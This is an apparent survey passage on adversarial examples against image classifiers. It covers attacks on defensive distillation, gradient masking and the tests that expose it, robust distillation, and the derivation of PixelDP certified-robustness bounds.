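- The L2 attack uses gradient descent from several starting points near the image. It writes each pixel as a function that can only take values between 0 and 1, so the result is always a valid image.
- The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it restores the pixel that contributed least and bars further changes to it, until the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.
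- The L-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold step by step. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because the search then swaps back and forth between two pixels with nearly equal changes.

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of a real image file. They used the first 1,000 test images of each data set and distilled the networks at T = 100. All three attacks succeeded every time, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The table gives the mean perturbation size for a random target class and for the hardest of the nine target classes.

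| Measure | Data set | Ordinary, random target | Distilled, random target | Ordinary, hardest target | Distilled, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 33 | 36 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 24 | 29 |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

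Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the perturbations for random targets were 13% to 25% larger after distillation. It understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity sizes rose by about 80%. But the ordinary network was so fragile that even this gain offers little protection. After distillation, the L-infinity size was 0.023, which changes each pixel by at most about 6 steps on a brightness scale of 255, compared with about 3 for the ordinary network.

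For the easiest target class on MNIST, the L0 attack needed to change 10 pixels on average after distillation, up from 8.5 on the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues had used the JSMA to estimate 108 pixels at T = 20.

They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the mean size of the perturbations found by the L2 attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Higher temperatures had therefore weakened the JSMA without moving the adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

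### Transfer from an ordinary network

Carlini and Wagner also tried a transfer attack from an ordinary network, which avoids using the distilled network's gradients. The distilled network may still correctly classify an example that only just crosses the ordinary network's decision boundary, so they looked for examples that the ordinary network misclassifies with high confidence. To find them, they replaced the 0 in f with −κ, which makes the search continue until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ.

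They first tried this with two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and neared 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

The distilled network was therefore somewhat harder to fool in this way, since a larger κ generally requires a larger perturbation. But saturated probabilities offer no protection, because the attacker computes every gradient on the other network. Carlini and Wagner recommend the test for other defences too, including any that hide their gradients completely. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised one.

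### Simple targeted attacks

Katzir and Elovici argue that an attack only had to be targeted to break defensive distillation, although the success of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack had made it seem that a sophisticated method was needed. They start from the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit zᵢ, which is Pᵢ − yᵢ, where Pᵢ is the probability of class i and yᵢ is 1 for the label used in the loss and 0 for the others.

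An untargeted attack computes the loss using the correct label. In the saturated network, the correct class has a probability of 1 and the others 0, so the slope of the loss with respect to every logit is zero. A targeted attack uses the target label instead, which makes the slope 0 − 1 = −1 for the target's logit and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct class's logit. These are the largest possible magnitudes, so saturation strengthens the signal that a targeted attacker needs.

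Katzir and Elovici tested this on networks that distinguished two MNIST digits. After distillation at T = 30, the untargeted fast gradient sign method and its version with many small steps both failed, while the targeted versions of both succeeded. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because there is only one wrong label. The untargeted attacks must therefore have missed existing adversarial examples, and their failure did not show that the network was robust.

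They also conclude that no defence can block targeted gradient attacks without making the network impossible to train, because training uses the same kind of gradient. This doesn't follow from their calculation. An attacker can use a large gradient to find which way to change the image, but the boundary may still be too far away to reach with a small perturbation.

Their result is also hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's statement that the fast gradient sign method, which they describe in its targeted form, fails on distilled networks because the gradients are almost always zero. Differences in software may explain the discrepancy. A program loses the gradient if it computes the target's probability, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm, but keeps it if it uses the formula Pᵢ − yᵢ directly.

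Larger logits would not fully explain distillation's effect. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still protects against the fast gradient sign method when the attacker divides the logits by T, and say that they cannot explain why. If a distilled network were an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, this division would restore the ordinary network's gradients, and the attack would work equally well on both.

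### Effects beyond the scaling

There is other evidence that distillation changes more than the size of the logits. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's label, not its gradients or probabilities. The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Scaling the logits cannot affect this attack because it never changes a label.

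The Boundary Attack found adversarial examples on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where the fast gradient sign method failed. In a test on 1,000 images per data set, distillation raised the median squared perturbation per pixel from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. Taking square roots gives L2 perturbations about 8% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's results show the same pattern of a small gain on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10 that still left the perturbations tiny.

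All of these attacks give upper bounds on r(x). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) provides lower bounds, in the form of L-infinity sizes below which no perturbation can produce a given target label. On two MNIST networks, the average bounds from its tighter method were 1.5 to 2.6 times larger after distillation at T = 100 than without a defence. On the smaller network, one of these bounds rose from 0.018 to 0.027 with distillation and to 0.147 with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. These increases are not conclusive evidence of a real gain in robustness, because a lower bound can also be larger when the method's approximations fit one network better than another. Distillation may help even less on other kinds of data. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) cites a test on text-processing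 networks in which it made little or no difference to robustness.

It is unclear whether soft labels contribute to these small gains. The labels are less soft than they seem, because the first network trains at temperature T and its logits can grow until its probabilities at that temperature are about as hard as an ordinary network's at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported much softer probabilities, with the highest averaging 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. But a network trained at T = 1 would give similar averages if its temperature were raised after training. For example, if one class's logit is 8 higher than nine other equal logits, its probability is 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.12 at T = 40.

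Katzir and Elovici left out the soft labels, training a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature and then using it at T = 1. They report that it matched full defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that the apparent protection came from the temperature. However, an attack that fails because of saturation will fail on both networks, so comparing them with such attacks cannot show whether soft labels move the decision boundary slightly further from the images.

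## Repairs to distillation and the wider problem of gradient masking

In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel responded to the attacks on defensive distillation. They accepted that attackers could evade the defence by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network or by using an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's. They designed a revised method to fix both weaknesses.

### Distillation with an outlier class

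The revised method still trains two networks in turn, but the second has an extra class for outliers, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The first network trains on hard labels at temperature 1. The defender then measures how uncertain it is about each training image by using dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. The image passes through the network N times with different neurons switched off. If pass m gives logits zᵐ(x), and their average over all passes is z̄(x), the uncertainty is

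u(x) = (1/N) · Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))².

The second network's labels give the outlier class a probability of α · u(x)/u_max and the correct class the rest, where u(x) is the image's uncertainty, u_max is the highest uncertainty of any image, and α is a constant. With α = 0.9, a clear 7 with a tenth of the maximum uncertainty gets 0.91 for "7" and 0.09 for "outlier". A badly written 7 with two thirds of the maximum gets 0.4 for "7" and 0.6 for "outlier", so the network learns to reject it. Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the training loss to deal with smaller perturbations. The term depends on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other digits.

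Little of the original method remains. The temperature stays at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the enlarged logits. The new labels give every wrong digit a probability of exactly zero, so they no longer contain the information about similar classes that Papernot and colleagues had credited in 2015 with providing the protection.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST with N = 20 and α = 0.9. The defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered test images correctly and labelled fewer than 1% as outliers. An undefended network classified 98.41% correctly. They counted an attack as a failure if the network gave the original label or chose the outlier class. Against the undefended network, the fast gradient method succeeded 90.8% of the time, the JSMA 92.2% and a version of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack 96.0%.

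The defended network resisted a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 size below 4, which is roughly equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14. Above a size of about 5, the perturbations began to alter the digit itself. The optimisation attack could still evade the defence when the attacker required the target's logit to lead by between 2 and 2.5.

Adversarial examples made on other networks, both defended and undefended, fooled the new network about as often as direct attacks did. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the revised method was less prone to gradient masking, but called their evaluation preliminary. The JSMA and the optimisation attack aimed at a random digit, whereas an attacker who wants any error can pick the easiest digit.

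None of the attacks was designed to exploit the new uncertainty labels. This matters because the defence works partly by detecting adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner evaded ten other detection methods with adaptive attacks, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Other researchers do not seem to have tested the revised method, so it is unclear how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

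### Flat gradients and nearby boundaries

Distillation is one case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier labels an input by finding the most similar training examples, so it has no useful gradient.

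A classifier with a single input shows why a zero gradient is not evidence of robustness. Let x be the brightness of one pixel, and let the classifier's score be

s(x) = 0 if x < 0.5, and 1 if x ≥ 0.5.

The classifier labels x "dark" when the score is 0 and "light" when it is 1. The score's slope is zero everywhere except at x = 0.5, where it is undefined. The boundary is 0.49 away from x = 0.01 but only 0.01 away from x = 0.49, yet the slope is zero at both points. Gradient descent moves x by a multiple of the slope, so it never leaves its starting point. But an attacker who tries random values within 0.02 of x = 0.49 will change the label about one time in four.

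The output of a distilled network has nearly this shape, because its enlarged logits make it switch very abruptly from one class to the other. Other defences lose their gradients for different reasons. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from how a defence is built. They describe three forms and an attack for each.

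A defence has shattered gradients if its gradients are missing or wrong. For example, it might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before an ordinary network sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the whole system is zero. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, and distillation fits best in this category because the computer rounds its tiny probabilities to zero. To attack the rounding defence, Athalye and colleagues run the image through it as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples. They call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

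Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, such as randomly resizing each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw can be misleading for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from a long chain of computation, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts an image before classification. The gradient is the product of the slopes of all the steps. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 each give a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to use. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

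### Attacks through a substitute

An attacker can also avoid a masked gradient by computing gradients on another model. In the single-pixel example, the attacker could query the classifier at a few brightness values and fit a smooth curve to the labels, such as 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))). At x = 0.49 this curve has a slope of about 2.5, so the attacker knows to brighten the pixel. Brightening it by 0.02 then crosses the real classifier's boundary.

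*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* does the same for image classifiers, using only the labels that the target returns. The attacker starts with a small set of images, gets the target's label for each and trains a substitute network on them. The attacker then doubles the set by adding a copy of each image, shifted slightly in the direction that most affects the substitute's output for that label. The new images reveal more about the target's boundaries. After several rounds of labelling and training, the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute.

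Papernot and his co-authors tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and ran on its own servers. Starting from only 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad, they trained a substitute that classified 67% of MNIST test images correctly. Even so, 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with this substitute fooled MetaMind's classifier at an L-infinity size of 0.3. When they started from 150 MNIST images instead, 84.24% did.

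They also trained distilled networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to these networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they used a substitute model to craft the adversarial examples.

The same comparison revealed gradient masking in a form of adversarial training. Against a network trained on perturbations of size 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, but attacks through a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. After training on perturbations of size 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the substitute gave the attacker almost no advantage.

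### How common the fault was

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attackers but none with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. At perturbation sizes for which robustness had been claimed, their new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, while the seventh kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The better known, which trains on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

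Researchers then began to test their defences more thoroughly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they studied, and reduced the accuracy of most of them to that of an undefended or baseline model. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but say they did not select them by result.

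Some of these defences had nothing to do with masking. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss function that did not properly measure success, so even maximising it perfectly could fail to fool the network. One defence masked gradients on purpose by keeping only the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input made the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

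Software errors also made defences look better than they were. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the versions of projected gradient descent in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the search even when only an earlier one had fooled the network.

In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and includes one attack that uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 defended models and found that accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points, as *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts.

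### Checks that expose masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, most of which an evaluator can find with existing attacks. Later papers add others. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes comparing different single-step attacks, since a large gap between their results suggests that the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) checks that the loss rises steadily with the size of a fast gradient step, and includes an attack that rescales the logits. The table applies these checks to defensive distillation.

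| Expected result without masking | Result for defensive distillation |
|---|---|
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box attacks | Failed: the fast gradient sign method worked through a substitute but not directly |
| Rescaling the logits makes little difference | Failed for the JSMA: success rose from 0.45% to 96.4% after Carlini and Wagner's changes |
| Different single-step attacks have similar success | Failed on two-digit networks: only the targeted version worked |
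| Loss rises steadily with step size | Would probably have failed: saturation keeps the loss almost flat until the image is near the boundary |
| Larger perturbations succeed more often, and unlimited ones always succeed | Would probably have failed: a zero gradient gives no direction at any size |
| Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one | Unclear: untargeted versions of both failed |
| Random sampling finds nothing that gradient attacks miss | No known test |

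The first check would have been the most practical in 2015, because it requires only a second, undefended network, and the tester doesn't need to understand why the gradients vanished. Random sampling works well on a single pixel but is much weaker on an image with hundreds of pixels, where very few random directions lead to a nearby boundary.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, describes the items on its checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. It also notes that independent testing can be slow, as Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to rebuild the ICLR defences as to test them.

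### Tests of recent defences

Some recent evaluations are much more thorough than those of distillation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that pass each image through a learned compression program to remove the perturbation. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks with approximate gradients, the classic pattern of masking. Another, which produced more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. Attacks using its true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, although approximate gradients sometimes worked better at the large L-infinity perturbation size of 16/255.

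*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies Athalye and colleagues' checks for gradient masking to its own defence and reports no sign of it. In one test, attacks grew stronger with more steps.

Masking still occurs by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks for reading votes often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Limited numerical precision then made the gradients zero, much as in distilled networks, and a modified loss function solved the problem. *Auto-ART* also describes faulty tests of defences that clean images with diffusion models (networks that generate images). The evaluators made only one random attempt per image and computed the gradients incorrectly, so the defences looked stronger than they were.

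Other researchers still design defences to mislead attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence against attackers who see only a model's scores and must estimate gradients from them. It biases the scores consistently in a misleading direction, so averaging many queries does not remove the error. It did better than two similar defences against the two adaptive attacks its developers tried. But a white-box attacker would not need these scores, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that developers' own adaptive attacks can miss serious weaknesses.

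Testing practice has therefore improved, but these individual papers do not show how many new defences would survive an independent attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, proofs and the ability to scale to large systems. According to the paper, adversarial training remains robust in experiments but scales poorly and does not protect against other types of perturbation.

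Automated attacks could make independent tests less work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models could break defences without human help. Its agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

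### Learning from a robust teacher

Researchers also continued to use distillation for robustness, but with a different kind of first network, or teacher. In defensive distillation, the teacher is unprotected. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that such a teacher is not robust. Projected gradient descent with 20 steps reduced its accuracy from 94.75% to 0.0%. The accuracy of a second network with the same architecture, distilled at a temperature of 30, also fell to 0.0%.

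A teacher network that had gone through adversarial training kept 44.46% accuracy under the same attack. A smaller student network learned from it by ordinary distillation, using only unaltered images. The student kept 38.21% accuracy under attack, so most of the teacher's robustness had carried over. But this depended on the teacher. Another adversarially trained teacher kept 45.75% accuracy, while its student kept only 5.46%.

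Their own method, adversarially robust distillation, also attacks the student during training. For each image x, it finds a perturbation δ that increases the student's loss, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

KL(S(x + δ), R(x)),

where S and R are the probabilities given by the student and the robust teacher, and KL measures the difference between them. The student thus learns to give the altered image the answer that the teacher gives the original one. With the first robust teacher, this raised the student's accuracy under attack to 50.22%, higher than the teacher's own.

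A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used a CIFAR-10 teacher that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. A student trained from it with Goldblum and colleagues' method kept only 41.66%, while the same network kept 46.46% after a form of adversarial training with no teacher.

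Lee and Chung gave more weight to training images whose adversarial examples, made to fool the student, also made the teacher uncertain. This raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.34%, which is an upper bound on its accuracy against every possible attack. With another teacher, the student's accuracy was 50.35% under AutoAttack and between 55% and 60% under three attacks that used no gradients. The gradient-free attacks were less effective than AutoAttack, so this test showed no sign of gradient masking.

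The failures may occur because a strong teacher can be confident about images that a smaller student cannot learn to classify robustly. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks with the same architecture, using several robust training methods. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer model, confident labels on such images make the student memorise noise, while uncertain labels prevent this.

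## How a privacy guarantee becomes a robustness guarantee

Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy to build a defence with a proof. If the privacy guarantee limits how much a small perturbation can change a classifier's scores, and one class leads by more than that limit allows, the perturbation cannot change the label.

### The image as a database

PixelDP treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. The table compares this with the clinic's noisy count.

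| Element | Clinic | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Database | all patient records | one image |
| Record | one patient | one pixel |
| Neighbouring databases | differ in one patient | differ by a small perturbation |
| Randomized output | noisy count | noisy class scores |
| Purpose of the guarantee | hide whether Anna has the disease | keep the label the same |

Lecuyer and colleagues call a randomized scoring function (ε, δ)-PixelDP if it satisfies the usual differential privacy inequality for every pair of images at most one unit apart. The defender chooses the norm and the unit, for example an L2 distance of 0.1 to protect against L2 perturbations of that size.

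The comparison between pixels and database records is closest for the L0 measure, where neighbouring images differ in one pixel by any amount. Under the L2 measure, neighbours can differ slightly in every pixel, so the guarantee covers many tiny changes at once, which is rarely necessary for a database.

Nothing about the image is kept secret, and Zhao calls this use of privacy "conceptual rather than sociological".

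Most research on differential privacy in machine learning tries to ensure that a trained model reveals little about any one training example. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that PixelDP's training procedure does not offer this protection, and that a network trained with differential privacy does not necessarily satisfy PixelDP. A hospital that trained a PixelDP classifier on its patients' scans would need a separate method to keep those scans private.

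### Why the scores must be random

An ordinary network always gives the same scores for the same image, and this prevents it from satisfying the inequality in any useful way. Consider again the single-pixel classifier, whose score jumps from 0 ("dark") to 1 ("light") at a brightness of 0.5. The probability of a score above 0.5 is 1 at a brightness of 0.51 and 0 at 0.49. If these two images are neighbours, the inequality becomes

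1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

so δ must be 1 whatever the value of ε. But every computation satisfies the inequality with δ = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The same argument applies to any deterministic network. To meet the privacy guarantee with δ below 1, it would have to give the same scores to any two neighbouring images. A chain of small steps connects any image to any other, so the network would have to give all images the same scores.

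Now suppose the classifier adds Laplace noise of scale 0.1 to the brightness before computing the score. It then outputs "light" in about 45% of runs at a brightness of 0.49 and about 55% at 0.51, so the sudden jump has become a gradual change. A shift of 0.02 in brightness corresponds to ε = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and the ratio of the two probabilities, 1.21, is below e^0.2, or 1.22.

A full network adds the noise to the image or at an early layer, and the guarantee extends to the scores because post-processing preserves differential privacy. The label from a single run is still random, so Lecuyer and colleagues base the prediction on expected scores. If A_k(x) is the noisy score for class k, the classifier returns the class with the highest E[A_k(x)], where E is the average over the noise. These averages are fixed for each image, so the classifier is deterministic.

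### A bound on the expected score

The derivation first turns the guarantee about probabilities into one about averages. Let A(x) be a random score between 0 and 1 that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For any neighbouring images x and x′,

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

The proof uses a standard way to compute an average from tail probabilities, the chances that the score exceeds each threshold t:

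E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A(x) > t] dt.

For example, suppose a score is 0.9 in half of all runs and 0.5 in the other half. The probability that the score exceeds a threshold t is 1 for t below 0.5, 0.5 for t between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 for t above 0.9. The area under this curve is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is the average score.

"The score exceeds t" describes a set of possible outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it at every threshold:

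Pr[A(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) > t] + δ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives E[A(x)] on the left and e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ on the right. The δ is unchanged because the interval has length 1. This completes the proof.

Lecuyer and colleagues describe the property as rather obvious, but say that nobody had stated it before. It depends on the score having a limited range. Zhao proves it for scores between 0 and b, where the last term becomes bδ. If scores had no upper limit and δ were above zero, a rare but enormous score could change the average by any amount.

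### The condition for a certificate

Suppose class k has the highest expected score on the original image x, and an attacker replaces x with a neighbouring image x′. The label stays the same if class k still has the highest expected score on x′. The bound limits how much each score can change.

Applying it to class k and rearranging gives the lowest value that its score can take:

E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε.

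Applying it with x and x′ swapped gives the highest value for any other class i:

E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The prediction is safe if the first value exceeds the second for every other class. It is enough to check the runner-up, the class with the second-highest expected score on x, because its upper limit is the highest. Requiring

(E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε > e^ε · max E[A_i(x)] + δ,

where the maximum runs over all classes except k, and multiplying both sides by e^ε gives the robustness condition of Lecuyer and colleagues:

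E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor is e^(2ε) because the attack can change both scores. It can divide the top score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by e^ε, so the top score must start more than e^(2ε) times as high as the runner-up's, even when δ is zero.

The δ term also has two parts. The 1 comes from the δ that the top score can lose before it is divided by e^ε. The e^ε comes from the δ that the runner-up can gain, which becomes e^ε · δ when both sides of the inequality are multiplied by e^ε. Even if every other class had an expected score of zero, class k would need an expected score above (1 + e^ε)δ.

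The condition uses only the expected scores on the original image, so the defender never has to examine the neighbouring images.

### A worked certificate

Suppose a network's expected scores for an image are 0.7 for "car", 0.2 for "truck" and 0.1 for "cat", and its noise gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 for perturbations of size 1. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, the score for "car" stays above 0.7/1.65 = 0.42, while "truck" stays below 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.33 and "cat" below 0.17. No perturbation of size 1 can therefore change the label. The condition also holds, since 0.7 is above e¹ × 0.2 = 0.54.

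Group privacy extends the guarantee to larger perturbations, with the size of the perturbation replacing the number of people in the group. Doubling the size of the perturbation doubles ε if the noise stays the same.

| Perturbation size | ε | δ | Lower limit for "car" | Upper limit for "truck" | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 1.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.374 | Yes |
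| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.54 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.38 | Yes |

With δ = 0, the limit is ε = 0.63, where e^(2ε) equals 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. This corresponds to a perturbation of size 1.25. At size 2 the argument fails, so it cannot rule out an adversarial example there, though there may not be one.

In the last row, δ = 0.05 raises the score that "car" needs from 0.54 to 0.68, so the prediction barely passes and would fail if δ were 0.06.

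Gaussian noise always needs a δ above zero, but the defender can choose its value. The same noise satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, with a smaller δ requiring a larger ε. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, combine the robustness condition with the formula for Gaussian noise. If p₁ is the top expected score and p₂ the runner-up's, the certified L2 size is

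L = σε / (Δ · √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε) / (p₁ − e^(2ε)p₂)))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the sensitivity of the part of the network before the noise. The defender tries values of ε up to 1 and keeps the largest result. Missing the best value does no harm, because the proof is valid for each ε.

For scores of 0.7 and 0.2, with noise added directly to the pixels so that Δ = 1, the best choice is ε of about 0.55 and δ of about 0.036, which gives a certified size of about 0.21σ. More noise gives a larger certificate if the scores stay the same, but in practice it makes images harder to classify.

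The nearest adversarial example can be considerably farther away than the certified distance. For example, in the single-pixel classifier with Laplace noise of scale 0.1, a brightness of 0.2 gives expected scores of 0.975 for "dark" and 0.025 for "light". The condition certifies changes up to 0.18, but the label doesn't change until the brightness reaches 0.5, a change of 0.3.

The condition loses this much because it limits the two scores separately, as if "dark" could shrink and "light" could grow by the full factor at the same time. The two scores must add up to 1, so "dark" falls only by as much as "light" rises. For "light" to win, its score must grow about twentyfold, from 0.025 to 0.5, which requires e^ε to be about 20, or ε = 3. This corresponds to a change of exactly 0.3. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the original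 privacy-based certificates as sound but loose, and later researchers derived tighter ones.

### What δ means for the certificate

δ is not the probability that the certificate is wrong, though it is easy to read it that way because researchers often describe δ as a small chance that privacy fails completely. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of a database's records in full, which satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, it would expose 50 people, so databases need a much smaller δ.

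Lecuyer and colleagues nevertheless used δ = 0.05 in their experiments. A comparable failure in an image classifier would be a score that doesn't depend on the image in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% is always 1 for the original image and 0 for the altered one. The output in those 5% of runs fully reveals which image the classifier received, but the expected scores for the two images differ by only 0.05, because a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1.

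A failure therefore changes an expected score by at most δ, which the last term of the condition already accounts for. If the expected scores are known exactly and satisfy the condition, the certificate holds with certainty even when δ is above zero.

Canonne adds that the mechanisms used in practice do not fail this abruptly. With Gaussian noise, for example, outputs that exceed the e^ε limit by a large factor are much rarer than those that exceed it slightly. A single pair of ε and δ leaves out this information, so the robustness condition has to allow for failures that Gaussian noise cannot produce. This is another reason the certificates are smaller than they could be.

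### Why averaging needs no privacy composition

A deep network is too complicated for its expected scores to be calculated exactly, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network many times with fresh noise and averaging the results. This may look like a mistake to readers who know differential privacy, because repeated releases weaken the guarantee. Under basic composition, the values of ε and δ add up. A hundred runs with ε = 0.5 would give a total ε of 50, and a factor of e^50 is too large to be a useful limit.

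The concern is justified for a database. If the clinic published its count 10,000 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the figures and find out whether the true count was 40 or 41, so the noise would no longer protect Anna.

The classifier's average score over many runs isn't private, but Lecuyer and colleagues' robustness guarantee doesn't require it to be. The guarantee concerns the expected score, and its proof uses the privacy of a single run. More runs give a more precise estimate of the expected score but don't change how much it can differ between neighbouring images. A finite number of runs leaves some error in the estimate, which the defender can control with standard statistics. This error is the only reason a PixelDP certificate can be wrong.

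Composition matters when one run contains several steps that each use the image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the defence removes noise from an image over many steps, and later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The image influences the final label through all the steps, so the proof has to add up their privacy losses. Averaging over repeated runs of the whole procedure would still add no further privacy loss.

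### Outputs that can be negative

Lecuyer and colleagues originally stated their bound for outputs in any limited range, including negative ones, and later corrected it. The original bound fails for a function that ignores its input and always returns −0.5. This function is perfectly private, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. But the bound requires −0.5 ≤ 1.65 × (−0.5) = −0.82, which is false. Multiplying a negative number by e^ε makes it smaller, so the supposed upper limit lies below the true value.

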